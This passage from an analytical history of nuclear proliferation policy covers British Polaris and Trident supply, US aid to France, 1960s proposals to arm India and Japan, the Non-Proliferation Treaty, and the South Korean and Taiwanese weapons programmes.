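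### From Blue Streak to Polaris

Britain still needed a way to deliver its warheads once Soviet air defences could stop its bombers. It had been developing Blue Streak, a liquid-fuelled ballistic missile for launch from underground silos. The silos were fixed and crews had to load liquid oxygen shortly before firing, so a Soviet surprise attack might have destroyed the missiles before launch. Its estimated cost was also rising steeply. In March 1960 Eisenhower offered Macmillan an alternative, Skybolt, an American ballistic missile that British bombers could release far from their targets. The British government cancelled Blue Streak as a weapon the following month.

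The military case against Blue Streak was strong, and Britain might have cancelled it anyway. But without the American offer of Skybolt, Britain would have had to start developing another missile or let its force age. To that extent the substitution effect was real, although it did not extend to the British warhead programme.

Late in 1962 the Kennedy administration decided to cancel Skybolt, which was behind schedule, over budget and less useful to the United States than its other missiles. The decision affected Britain, which had no part in it. Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December. According to their *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy offered to continue developing Skybolt if Britain paid half of the remaining cost. Macmillan declined because he doubted that it would work. He also turned down Hound Dog, an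 American air-launched cruise missile, and asked for Polaris, a missile that submarines fire from underwater.

Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris missiles without warheads "on a continuing basis". Britain would build the submarines and warheads, assign the force to NATO and target it under NATO plans. Both leaders also agreed to work for the Multilateral Force. Macmillan obtained one exception. Britain could use the missiles for its own purposes when "supreme national interests" were at stake, and the British government alone would decide when they were. The terms for the earlier dual-key Thor missiles had been much tighter. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States kept the warheads (UK government, 1958).

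The *Polaris Sales Agreement*, signed on 6 April 1963, turned the Nassau terms into a contract. Britain paid the same prices as the US Navy plus 5 per cent towards research and development done after January 1963, so it paid almost nothing for the earlier work that had produced the missile. The United States also supplied spare parts, training and the use of its test ranges. It provided technical documents for British manufacture only as far as maintenance, repair and modification required. Britain learned to maintain the missile without acquiring an industry that could make one, so it remained a customer.

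| Part of the force | Polaris, from 1968 | Trident, from 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile and its guidance | Bought from the United States | Drawn from a pool shared with the US Navy |
| Launch and fire-control equipment | Bought from the United States | Bought from the United States |
| Submarine | Built in Britain | Built in Britain |
| Reactor | British, developed from an American design | British |
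| Warhead | Made in Britain | Made in Britain, with some American non-nuclear parts |
| Order to fire | British prime minister | British prime minister |

### Trident, and how far Britain can act alone

Britain had to maintain its own weapons work to keep receiving American help. A British planning document, *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987*, records that the United States withdrew support from all but basic technology when British nuclear testing stopped. It dates the pause to 1963–71, although Britain tested in Nevada in 1964 and 1965 and then not until 1974. The exchanges recovered after Britain showed that it could complete a warhead alone for Chevaline, an upgrade to Polaris that cost about £1 billion and that governments concealed from the public until 1980. The document calls this demonstration, together with tests of advanced designs, the key to the nuclear side of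 Trident. The United States thus rewarded Britain for continuing its warhead programme, whereas the argument for supply rests on the assumption that a supplied state will let its own programme lapse.

In an *Exchange of Notes* of 19 October 1982, the two governments extended the Polaris agreement to the Trident II missile. Britain then put the cost of its whole Trident programme at about £7.5 billion. Its first Trident submarine went on patrol in 1994. Britain is now building four replacements and has budgeted £31 billion for them, plus £10 billion for contingencies. The 1958 agreement remains in force, and in 2024 the two governments removed the need to renew its provisions on materials and equipment every ten years.

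Britain can fire its missiles without American permission. The prime minister gives the order, the crew needs no American code, and the missile steers by its own instruments and the stars rather than by satellite signals. According to Wikipedia's *Polaris Sales Agreement*, the original sale gave the United States assurances about use but no veto.

But Britain depends on the United States to keep the force in service. The missiles go back to a base in the state of Georgia for maintenance, and Britain has no factory that could make replacements. In 2014 the Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, judged that if American cooperation ended completely, the force would probably last for months rather than years. A British government could therefore defy the United States much more easily in a sudden crisis than in a long quarrel. In the three senses of proliferation, Britain possesses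 its weapons and controls their use, but it can build only part of the system.

### What Washington withheld from France, and what it offered

French governments made the main decisions towards a bomb in the mid-1950s, and France tested one in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, President Eisenhower was willing to share weapons technology with France, but the law prevented it, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, preferred to delay. Within a year of its defence agreement with Britain, the United States made one with France that a historical account held by ICAAD calls "more restricted". It allowed France to buy enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. The United States withheld warhead designs, a submarine reactor of the kind Britain had received,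 and help with long-range missiles.

Under Kennedy, some Pentagon officials wanted to help France, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk opposed them, partly because of the effect on West Germany. Kennedy briefly opened another possibility at Nassau when he proposed to supply France with Polaris too. The *Time* article *France* reported that nobody could say what final form the offer might take. According to a French record of a conversation with Kennedy, published by the European history archive CVCE (2001), Kennedy argued that agreements like Nassau could prevent proliferation. The French official replied that other European states, starting with Germany, would in time want their own nuclear weapons. Kennedy also conceded that France was more independent than Britain but less advanced, and that nobody knew when it could make a thermonuclear warhead to fit Polaris.

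De Gaulle refused the offer at a press conference on 14 January 1963, where he also rejected Britain's entry into the European Economic Community. France had no use for Polaris missiles, he said in the text published by CVCE, because it had neither submarines to launch them nor thermonuclear warheads to arm them. The same terms would therefore have given Britain a nearly complete weapon and France a missile it could not arm for years. But de Gaulle would have refused even if France had been further along in developing them. He also argued that American nuclear power might not respond at once to every danger facing Europe and France, and that placing French weapons in a multilateral force under foreign command would contradict the purpose of having them.

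Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, had provided the theory behind this position. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thought the consequences of nuclear war were so severe that no aggressor would believe a threat to fight one on another country's behalf, so leading states needed their own nuclear weapons. If Gallois was right, even an excellent guarantee could not replace a national force, and a better missile would not change that.

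Two more approaches failed. On 2 January 1963 London authorised its ambassador in Paris to tell the French that it would consider nuclear cooperation once the talks on British membership of the Community succeeded. *The Independent* reports that the ambassador feared de Gaulle would "swallow any bait we offer him without taking the hook". Britain also needed American consent to share what it had learned from the United States. The Kennedy administration tried again that summer. According to *Time*'s *Cold War*, it was willing to pass on nuclear know-how if France accepted some form of multilateral deterrent, but de Gaulle did not want to be indebted. In April 1964 the Johnson administration made refusal formal policy in National Security Action Memorandum 294, which barred help with French warheads and strategic delivery systems.

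### The force France built, and the help it later received

France's original plan was for 50 medium-range bombers, a handful of missiles and one nuclear submarine, at a cost of $1.3 billion over five years. *Time* reported in another article, *France*, that members of parliament complained that so small a force would be expensive and still leave France far behind the superpowers. The actual programme grew much larger. Mirage IV bombers went on alert in 1964, land-based missiles followed in 1971 and the first missile submarine began patrols in January 1972. At its height in the 1960s, the nuclear programme took around half of the French defence equipment budget.

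The American refusal probably slowed this work. France took eight and a half years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, in August 1968, while Britain had taken about five without American designs. Disagreement among French scientists also caused delay, so American policy cannot account for the whole difference. The French force also depended partly on American equipment, because its Mirage bombers relied on tanker aircraft to reach Soviet targets. The United States had sold France these tankers in the early 1960s, before the 1964 memorandum.

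Richard Nixon changed the policy in secret. He concluded that the French programme could not be stopped and should be used as leverage, according to a press report carried by DefenceTalk. According to the Wilson Center's documents, the change began in February 1970, when Nixon met President Georges Pompidou, who admitted that French missiles might not reach their targets. In March 1971 Nixon approved what his adviser Henry Kissinger called "minimal aid". French engineers would send summaries of technical problems with their existing missiles, and American experts would reply with advice. The French said that this saved them time and money. In 1973 and 1975 Washington widened the programme to subjects such as protecting missiles and their warheads against nuclear explosions.

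The most sensitive French request concerned warhead triggers. In 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for "negative guidance", in which American scientists would tell French scientists when they were on the wrong path. Kissinger thought this would avoid the legal ban on handing over designs. The documents do not show when such guidance began, and in 1975 American officials were still telling the French that the law was an obstacle. Interviews by the political scientist Richard Ullman, who revealed the programme in 1989, suggest that cooperation was most intense under Jimmy Carter.

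Kissinger rationed the information to get political returns. He hoped to exploit French rivalry with Britain to keep the European Community from uniting against American interests. Gerard Smith, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had begged him in 1970 not to help at all, because it could harm relations with West Germany and arms talks with Moscow. Nixon responded to the neighbour effect by keeping the aid secret, which also kept other allies from asking for the same. No European state is known to have started a weapons programme because of the American aid, but the aid stayed hidden for almost two decades, so this is weak evidence of how neighbours would have reacted to an open offer.

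### Comparing the outcomes

The two policies had the same effect on the number of states with the bomb. Britain had tested one before the supply began, and refusing France's requests did not stop its first test or the larger force that followed. The policies did differ in how they affected what each state could build. France acquired the industries to make every major part of its force, while Britain stopped developing long-range missiles and has depended on American ones ever since. Supply therefore reduced Britain's independent capability in missiles while keeping its existing arsenal modern.

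By supplying Polaris, the United States may have kept Britain from giving up nuclear weapons. If Kennedy had refused, Britain might have built another missile or worked with France, but it might also have let its nuclear force lapse as the bombers became obsolete, leaving one fewer nuclear-armed state. Some American officials hoped for this, and the Labour Party, which won the 1964 election, had campaigned against the Nassau deal. Macmillan's determination at Nassau makes it unlikely that he would have given up the force, but a later government facing the full cost of a replacement could have done so.

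Freedman and Michaels (2019) argue in *A NATO Nuclear Force* that Washington's insistence on tight control in these years risked driving one European country after another to build its own arsenal. That may have been a danger in West Germany, but it cannot explain the French bomb, which was well under way before Kennedy took office. To have a real chance of stopping it, the United States would have had to offer France some control over nuclear weapons by the mid-1950s, when American law did not allow even Britain that much. In September 1958 de Gaulle proposed that France join the United States and Britain in deciding world strategy, including the use of nuclear weapons, but Eisenhower declined. Accepting might have eased the quarrel within NATO, but France was already preparing its test, and de Gaulle had shown no willingness to give up the bomb in return.

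The best evidence of what France would accept comes from the 1970s, when it readily took American advice once Washington stopped asking it to place its forces under a common command. It did so because the advice improved missiles that France designed, owned and controlled. Britain also cared about independence, but it was content to control the warhead and the order to fire while someone else made the missile. For de Gaulle, independence included being able to make the weapon, so he could have welcomed only supply that helped France build its own.

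## Arming India and Japan, or banning transfers to all

In April 1964 the Johnson administration barred American help with French nuclear weapons. Two months later, as Nicholas Miller (*Stopping the Bomb*, 2018) has documented, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked senior officials whether anyone had seriously looked at giving nuclear weapons to India once China had them. He noted that the government had no position on whether to oppose further nuclear-armed states after a Chinese test. In 1968 the United States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to give nuclear weapons to anyone. The debate in those four years was mostly about whether nuclear weapons in friendly countries would lead less friendly countries to acquire them.

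### Plans for an Asian stockpile

The idea predated the Chinese bomb. In February 1961 an American Air Force study proposed persuading Japan and India to consider defensive nuclear weapons and offering Australia an offensive capability. That September George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, suggested helping a friendly Asian power to "beat Communist China to the punch", and thought India the most likely candidate. Rusk vetoed McGhee's proposal, *Anticipatory Action Pending Chinese Communist Demonstration of Nuclear Capability*, writing that he was not convinced that the United States should depart from its opposition to more national nuclear forces.

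Some officials expected a Chinese bomb to change little. In *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1963), a draft for the State Department's planners, Robert Johnson estimated that China's one known plutonium reactor could supply only one or two crude weapons a year. American forces could destroy China as a functioning state, while China would be unable to reach the United States for many years. He concluded that the bomb's only direct military value to China would be to deter an attack on its mainland. But he also expected China to use it to frighten its neighbours and discourage them from asking for American help, a danger that military superiority alone could not remove.

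China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. India had lost a border war to China two years earlier and had no nuclear-armed ally. In November Rusk told colleagues that he could imagine situations in which it would be desirable for India or Japan to have its own nuclear weapons. He had asked a committee to consider a US-supplied nuclear stockpile for the Far East. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, Walt Rostow (1964) asked whether Washington should move towards a collective Asian defence effort that included nuclear weapons and had Japan and India as members. He thought officials had to address each government's particular reasons for wanting a bomb. He saw national pride and an unusually strong security motive in India, and thought the Japanese feared the Soviet Union more than China and had long lived under American protection.

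The Pentagon's version went furthest. On 4 December Rusk received a study by John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, which suggested giving nine countries access to American nuclear weapons: India and Pakistan in South Asia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in East Asia, and Thailand, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand further south. George Perkovich describes the study in his book *India's Nuclear Bomb*, and Rediff's *US planned arming India with nukes during sixties* (1999) carried a Reuters account of his findings. The United States would provide low-yield tactical weapons if China attacked, and the recipients would deliver them. McNaughton wanted to prevent an Indian bomb, but also to find a way to use nuclear weapons against China without a direct clash between the United States and the Soviet Union. Because the plan was partly a way to have other countries fight a nuclear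 war, it is only weak evidence of how far American officials believed in the substitution effect.

### What India would have received

The most detailed surviving description of the scheme dates from June 1966, after China's third test. George Ball, then acting secretary of state, sent President Johnson a paper on India with a memorandum headed *NSC Meeting, June 9, 1966*. The paper said India would almost certainly go nuclear within a few years unless something new happened. One remedy it examined was nuclear sharing. India would provide the aircraft or other means of delivery, and the United States would hand over warheads if China attacked. Until then India would neither possess nor control a nuclear weapon.

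This resembled the dual-key arrangements in Europe, except that India was non-aligned and belonged to no joint command. Once India had the warheads, Washington would have had little control over them. The drafters saw this distance as an advantage, because Indians rather than Americans would strike the Chinese targets. India would also get something more tangible than a promise.

The drafters also listed the difficulties. India wanted to remain at least formally non-aligned and to keep Soviet goodwill, since Moscow gave it economic and military aid. Pakistan, Japan and America's other Asian allies would react. Congress might object, and the United States might have to bear much of the cost. The scheme also had to give India a nuclear role large enough to satisfy it but no larger than Washington could accept. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that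 sharing would only delay an Indian decision to build a bomb. The drafters replied that such a delay might one day be well worth having. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), did not want the arrangement at all.

The alternatives also had problems. India would have welcomed a joint American and Soviet guarantee, but Moscow refused to join one. Secret American assurances would probably leak, and while they stayed secret they could not reassure the Indian public, whose demands were the main source of pressure for a bomb. Even help with air defence might increase that pressure, because studying how to stop Chinese missiles could convince Indian officials that only their own nuclear missiles could protect India.

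Ball had recommended that the National Security Council discuss Indonesia instead. Johnson raised India anyway and stressed that other countries would undoubtedly follow if India acquired nuclear weapons. None of this is known to have led to an offer to share warheads with India. India's non-alignment would have made acceptance unlikely, and by then Washington was focusing mainly on a treaty.

### The Gilpatric committee

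In November 1964 Johnson had already appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, to look harder at the general question. It considered four courses, which ranged from allowing some friendly states to arm, to making the prevention of new arsenals the first aim of American foreign policy. At the opening meeting Gilpatric said some people in government thought proliferation might be inevitable and in some cases even desirable.

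The committee rejected that view in its report of 21 January 1965, which the Office of the Historian has published. Its members understood the temptation to accept an Indian or Japanese bomb as a counterweight to China's, but they believed that if either country decided to acquire one, Pakistan, Israel and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) would probably decide to do the same. They thought it unrealistic to hope that Germany and other European countries would then hold back. They feared that, without energetic measures, the number of nuclear powers could begin to increase within months.

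The first links in the chain depended mainly on fear, since Pakistan feared India, and Egypt and Israel feared each other. The last link, to West Germany, depended on status, as Foster (1964) had explained two months earlier in *Program to Limit the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. West Germany might accept a share in the proposed Multilateral Force as long as few countries had anything better. If India, Israel, Japan or Sweden acquired its own bomb, the Germans would come to feel that they had settled for second-class status.

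When Rusk met the committee on 7 January, he still did not consider non-proliferation the overriding element in foreign relations. He said that the prime minister of India or Japan had to look at the question quite differently from an American official, and that an Asian defence community able to draw on an American stockpile might be one solution. Gilpatric asked him how the government could proceed case by case when each case had so much impact on the others. McNamara had earlier been open to an Asian nuclear force, but he told the committee the same day that nobody could control selective proliferation. The historian Hal Brands regards McNamara's briefing as decisive.

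In place of weapons, the committee proposed a mixture of protection and pressure:

- **India** might receive a credible assurance of American action against a nuclear attack, in exchange for a commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. It would also get support for a larger role at the United Nations and for prestigious science in fields such as health. If it chose the bomb, Washington would reconsider its aid.
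- **Japan** would have its existing defence commitment reaffirmed and, if necessary, strengthened.
- **Israel** would keep American assurances against being overrun by Egypt only while it stayed non-nuclear.

The members agreed on preventing a German bomb but disagreed on how. Several thought that a jointly owned Atlantic force, or something like it, might be essential. Others believed that consultation and further use of the existing dual-key arrangements would be enough, especially as France and the Soviet Union would strongly oppose a German bomb. Washington could also tell Bonn that American troops would not stay in a nuclear-armed Germany. A third group wanted more emphasis on reunification, which they considered incompatible with a German bomb. The committee did not settle the question but recommended that work on a treaty go ahead anyway. The later collapse of the joint fleet showed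 that the members who thought consultation would be enough were right.

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned Johnson that Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations, so there was to be no public discussion of the report for the time being, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. In July Rusk told the West German ambassador that Washington would not show the report to other governments either, according to a record held by the National Security Archive. Johnson had meanwhile ordered ACDA, the agency most sympathetic to the committee, to draw up a programme for preventing the further spread of nuclear weapons.

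### Why Washington moved to a general ban

Miller argues that fear of such chains turned a selective American policy into a universal one. In his account, an enemy's bomb is bad for the United States, so preventing it is usually worthwhile. An ally's bomb may make the ally less obedient, but it also helps to deter a shared enemy, and stopping it may lose the ally's goodwill or require a new security commitment. If these cases were independent, Washington would do best to choose which bombs to oppose. A general ban makes sense when officials expect an ally's bomb to lead states that are not allies to acquire their own.

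China's test raised that expectation more than earlier tests had. When the Soviet Union, Britain and France tested, their main adversaries already had the bomb, whereas most of China's neighbours had none. China was also poor, which suggested to other governments that they could afford a programme too. Before the test, American intelligence analysts had expected proliferation to remain rare. In a June 1963 estimate, they judged that India probably would not start a weapons programme in response to a Chinese explosion. Kennedy was willing to help France in the same period.

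Scholars disagree about why the superpowers backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that they wanted to control their allies. France and China had shown them that an ally with its own bomb no longer needs its patron, so the superpowers agreed to stop other allies from getting one. Dane Swango argues that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and India, and that it treated all non-nuclear states equally only to make it easier for those two to accept.

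The Gilpatric report contains evidence for the first explanation, a wish for control. The committee warned that American influence would wane as more nations acquired nuclear weapons, called France's insistence on an independent force unacceptable, and hoped to merge Britain's force into a joint one. But France's independence was already obvious when Kennedy offered it Polaris missiles, so a wish for control doesn't easily explain why policy hardened only later. Swango's account fits the negotiators' priorities well. ACDA's deputy director said in August 1965 that India was the most immediate problem, while Soviet diplomats had complained about Germany for years. Yet American officials cared so much about India partly because they expected other countries to copy it, so Swango's explanation overlaps considerably with Miller's.

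Miller's account also has a problem with timing. The ban on aid to France and ACDA's first warnings of a chain came before the test, although officials were already expecting it. Washington also kept the option of a joint fleet open for well over a year after the committee reported. Fear of a chain gave officials a reason to want a general ban, but the treaty also depended on the fleet failing because of alliance politics and on the Soviet government being worried about Germany. Miller is explaining American policy, and his argument is persuasive on that narrower question.

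### What Articles I and II forbid

The treaty's wording determined which kinds of supply it would allow. Foster's programme of November 1964 would have barred nuclear powers from transferring weapons into the "national control" of individual states. That phrase would have permitted the joint fleet, because no single nation would have controlled it. The Soviet draft of September 1965 would have banned even a right to take part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966 the two sides had tentatively agreed on a text between these positions, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

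Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty defines as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, directly or indirectly "to any recipient whatsoever", or "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving such weapons or control over them, manufacturing them, or seeking or accepting help to manufacture them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot avoid them by calling its explosion peaceful.

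For the forms of supply in this history, the articles have these effects:

| Form of supply | Under Articles I and II |
|---|---|
| Selling or giving a warhead to any state or group of states | Forbidden |
| Helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make one | Forbidden |
| Helping Britain or France to improve its own warheads | Not forbidden |
| Selling missiles or aircraft without warheads | Not forbidden |
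| Keeping warheads in an ally's country under the supplier's custody | Not mentioned |
| Promising to use one's own weapons in an ally's defence | Not forbidden |

The ban therefore ruled out a jointly owned fleet of armed missiles but left most existing American arrangements alone. As the United States read it, the ban would even have allowed the scheme for India, provided the warheads stayed in American custody until war came. The treaty also restricted latent capability much less tightly than possession and control. As it neared approval at the United Nations, a State Department analyst warned that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", withdraw, and quickly acquire a weapon. The warning appears in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, which also describes resistance in Australia, where atomic energy officials were confident they could build a weapon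 "on short notice".

### The dispute over wartime use

Stationing bombs in Germany or Italy is easy to defend in peacetime, because American guards keep them and no transfer takes place. It is harder to defend the American president's release of a bomb to an allied pilot. In 1967 the United States answered its allies' questions about the draft treaty in writing and showed the answers to the Soviet Union. According to these answers, the treaty did not deal with deployments on allied territory, since they involved no transfer unless there was a decision to go to war, at which time the treaty would "no longer be controlling". The Johnson administration sent the answers to the Senate in July 1968.

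Defenders of nuclear sharing rely heavily on this record. Soviet negotiators knew of the American interpretation and concluded the treaty anyway, and other governments could read it before they ratified. Alberque's history of the negotiations supports this view, and Dobrynin's earlier acceptance of the dual-key bombs fits it too. Defenders add that the host countries gave up the option of building their own nuclear weapons in return, so the treaty would have lost some of its most important members if it had been interpreted as banning sharing.

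Critics answer that the text contains no exception for war, and that its withdrawal clause, which requires three months' notice, would hardly be needed if the treaty lapsed when fighting began. Dozens of states signed on the first day, about a week before the answers went to the Senate, and an understanding between two superpowers and some allies does not obviously bind the rest. In 1985 the parties spoke of preventing proliferation "under any circumstances". Critics also object to peacetime training, in which pilots from non-nuclear states prepare to do what Article II forbids. The non-aligned states have long raised such objections. Russia took them up in the 2010s and later made a similar arrangement with Belarus.

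Defenders of nuclear sharing have the better case on peacetime stationing, which the treaty's wording and decades of practice support. Their case for wartime release is weaker because it depends on the treaty ceasing to apply just when a transfer would breach it. No court has ruled on the question, and the answer would probably matter little in a war that had reached nuclear release. In practice, sharing affects diplomacy by giving other governments an example to cite when they complain that the treaty treats its members unequally.

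### How far the chain ran

Five states had nuclear weapons at the end of 1964, and nine have them today. The second column of the table shows the chain that the Gilpatric committee and a State Department paper of December 1964 predicted.

| State | Expected trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| India | China's test | Exploded a device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998 |
| Japan | China's test | No bomb; ratified the NPT in 1976 |
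| Pakistan | An Indian bomb | Began a weapons programme in 1972 and tested in 1998 |
| Israel | An Indian or Japanese bomb | Probably had its first weapons by 1967 |
| Egypt | An Indian or Japanese bomb | No bomb; ratified in 1981 |
| Australia, Indonesia | Indian and Japanese bombs | No bomb; ratified in 1973 and 1979 |
| West Germany | The spread of bombs elsewhere | No bomb; ratified in 1975 |

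The sequence from China to India to Pakistan is the best evidence for the chain, but even there the connections are weak. India waited almost ten years after China's first test before its own explosion, and domestic politics and prestige played a part as well as China. Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started the weapons programme soon after India defeated his country in the conventional war of December 1971, more than two years before the Indian explosion made the work more urgent. Israel began its programme with French help in the 1950s, without following an Asian example. South Africa, which later built six weapons and dismantled them, and North Korea, which first tested in 2006, acted for reasons that had little to do with this chain.

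The forecast can still be defended as a warning that people heeded. The committee described what would happen if Washington did little, and Washington then did a good deal, so Japan and Germany may have gone without bombs because of the NPT and American protection. India's explosion in 1974 is a somewhat fairer test, because the forecast implied that it would lead other countries to build bombs. West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The chain extended only to Pakistan, which had a bitter quarrel with India and no dependable nuclear protector.

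None of this shows what would have happened if India had hosted American warheads instead of building its own. Ball's drafters expected Pakistan to respond to an Indian bomb by seeking weapons or support from the United States, China or the Soviet Union. Pakistan might well have responded the same way to an American stockpile for India, and it did later receive Chinese help with its own bomb. Sharing might therefore have prevented an Indian programme but not a Pakistani one.

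### The idea returns

The selective approach never quite disappeared. In January 1974, a few months before India's nuclear explosion, the Strategic Studies Center's *Implications of Indian and/or Japanese Nuclear Proliferation for U.S. Defense Policy Planning* advised judging an Indian or Japanese bomb by its effect on the balance of power. The Nautilus Institute's *Playing the Japan Nuclear Card* recounts that Donald Trump suggested during his first presidential campaign that Japan and South Korea might do well to acquire nuclear weapons, and later denied it. By 2026 the experts CSIS interviewed were divided over the idea.

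The United States could decide not to punish a South Korean or Japanese programme, but Article I now bars it from helping with one or even encouraging it. This would remain true if the ally left the treaty. Because the treaty's definition depends on the 1967 date, Japan would still count as a non-nuclear-weapon state after withdrawing and testing a bomb, and the United States would have to withdraw as well before it could assist. In practice, the United States could only permit friendly proliferation, so the ally would have no American help during the dangerous years of building that Dalton describes.

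Hoell mainly doubts that selective arming would stop at a few allies, while Dalton worries more that a friend may not remain one. The record since 1964 partly supports the view that the risk of a chain of proliferation is exaggerated, since one new arsenal has seldom led quickly to another. But Japan and West Germany, whose restraint did most to break the chain, had an American guarantee that they largely believed. Allies are now discussing their own weapons because they trust that guarantee less, and a neighbour that has also lost trust in it has less reason to hold back than Japan had in 1976.

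## When supply was withdrawn: South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan

Japan and West Germany kept their American protection throughout the Cold War, so we cannot tell from their restraint what they would have done without it. South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan each lost part of what the United States had supplied, while the danger from their main enemy stayed much the same. If supply restrains a recipient, weapons work should be absent while the supply lasts, start or speed up when the supplier cuts it, and slow down when it is restored. American pressure often came in the same months as reassurance, which makes it harder to separate their effects.

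### South Korea

The United States first deployed nuclear weapons in South Korea in January 1958. By 1967 it had about 950 there, including bombs, artillery shells and short-range rockets, all in American custody. South Korea also had a defence treaty with the United States and hosted more than 60,000 American troops. Yet President Park Chung-hee began secret work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, when hundreds of the American warheads were still in the country.

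| Date | American supply and pressure | South Korean nuclear work |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–71 | Richard Nixon withdraws an infantry division, about 20,000 troops | Park founds a weapons research agency, and a secret committee backs a nuclear bomb |
| 1972–74 | The nuclear weapons and the remaining troops stay | Seoul negotiates with France for a reprocessing plant and plans a plutonium bomb |
| 1975 to January 1976 | Washington threatens reactor finance and the security relationship | Seoul ratifies the NPT, then cancels the French plant |
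| 1977–79 | Jimmy Carter plans to withdraw all ground troops and the nuclear weapons, then suspends the plan | Officials discuss a bomb again, and fuel research continues |
| 1982 | Ronald Reagan has promised to keep the troops | Scientists secretly separate a tiny amount of plutonium |
| 1991 | The last nuclear weapons leave, and most troops stay | Seoul and Pyongyang agree to renounce nuclear weapons, enrichment and reprocessing |

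The withdrawal of American troops better explains when the work started. The nuclear weapons cannot explain the timing, because Washington had not removed them by then. North Korean commandos had tried to kill Park in January 1968, and American reluctance to retaliate had already shaken his confidence. Nixon then told Asian allies to provide most of the manpower for their own defence and withdrew a division over Park's objections.

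Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, argues that allies generally judge an American guarantee more by the troops on their territory than by tactical nuclear weapons, because troops can fight and an attack on them would draw the United States into the war. A large one-sided withdrawal therefore raises an ally's fear of abandonment far above its usual level, and the ally may respond with anything from cautious preparations to a full weapons programme. He describes a meeting in mid-1977, after Carter had promised to bring the ground troops home, at which a South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for the same "nuclear umbrella policy" that Japan had. The request baffled the ambassador, because South Korea already had a treaty and American nuclear weapons, while Japan had only the treaty. Evidently the weapons did not reassure the scientist if the troops were about to leave.

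Park cancelled the French plant in January 1976 under American pressure. India's nuclear explosion of May 1974 had made Washington watch for other programmes, and it told Park that the plant would endanger the financing of South Korea's next power reactor and the wider security relationship. Restored supply cannot explain the cancellation. American officials had publicly repeated their commitment in 1975, but South Vietnam had fallen that April and the guarantee looked no firmer than it had two years before. The pressure stopped the purchase, but it didn't remove the motive. Lanoszka points out that South Korea was an easy target because its programme was at such an early stage. He adds that the scare during Carter's presidency came after Washington had apparently closed the matter, and that violations of inspection rules continued into the early 1980s.

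The 1991 withdrawal comes closest to testing the effect of the stationed weapons alone. That autumn, President George H. W. Bush brought home nearly all American ground-based tactical nuclear weapons worldwide, more because of the collapsing Soviet Union than because of Korea. South Korea did not return to a weapons programme. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea was by then much richer and better armed, and had recently opened relations with Moscow. The United States was also withdrawing about 7,000 troops in those years, which shows that a modest, negotiated troop cut need not have the effect that Nixon's had. Still, South Korea started work on a bomb while it hosted hundreds of American warheads and did not resume after they were gone, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warheads had been restraining it.

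### Taiwan

Taiwan also hosted American nuclear weapons from 1958, first on Matador cruise missiles and later as bombs for aircraft. It had a defence treaty with the United States from 1955. China's nuclear test in October 1964 made Chiang Kai-shek's government doubt that American protection was enough. By 1967 his officials had a plan, costing about $140 million, to buy a heavy-water reactor, a plant to make heavy water and a reprocessing plant. In 1969 Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada of the same general type that India used to produce the plutonium for its 1974 explosion. The reactor began operating in 1973.

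The last American nuclear weapons left Taiwan in July 1974, so the work began at least seven years before the withdrawal. It continued afterwards, but too much else was happening to trace any sharp change to the withdrawal. Nixon had visited Beijing in February 1972 and promised to eventually withdraw all American forces from Taiwan, which had already lost its seat at the United Nations. Taiwan's protector was improving relations with its enemy, which gave its government reasons to want a bomb whether or not American nuclear weapons stayed on the island.

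The United States put pressure on Taiwan at each stage of the programme. It blocked the purchase of a West German reprocessing plant in 1973. In September 1976, after inspectors had found irregularities, Taiwan promised not to reprocess, and over the next two years it gave in to American demands to close facilities and hand over plutonium. The United States then recognised the government in Beijing and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan on 1 January 1980. Taiwan resumed weapons-related work in the 1980s and stopped in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States and the Reagan administration demanded that the research reactor shut down.

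The 1988 episode in Taiwan separates the effect of pressure from that of supply better than anything in the South Korean record. By then Taiwan had no American nuclear weapons, garrison or defence treaty, so Washington could not threaten to take them away. But Taiwan still relied on the United States for arms and for fuel for its nuclear power stations. Lanoszka argues that such economic and technological dependence gives a guarantor its best leverage. He thinks threatening to withdraw protection is more likely to backfire, and questions how it could reverse an interest in the bomb that fear of abandonment produced.

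One answer is that a conditional threat leaves the ally a way to keep its protection. In a survey of 110 foreign-policy officials and experts from sixteen European NATO countries between November 2023 and March 2024, average support for a national bomb was 1.9 on a five-point scale. It rose to 2.35 in scenarios where the American president announced, without conditions, that he would not defend their country or would withdraw all forces from it. When he offered to drop the threat in return for higher defence spending, support rose only to 2.18. The differences are small, and the condition concerned spending rather than a nuclear programme, but the results suggest that a threat can be less damaging than an actual withdrawal.

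### Arms or a commitment

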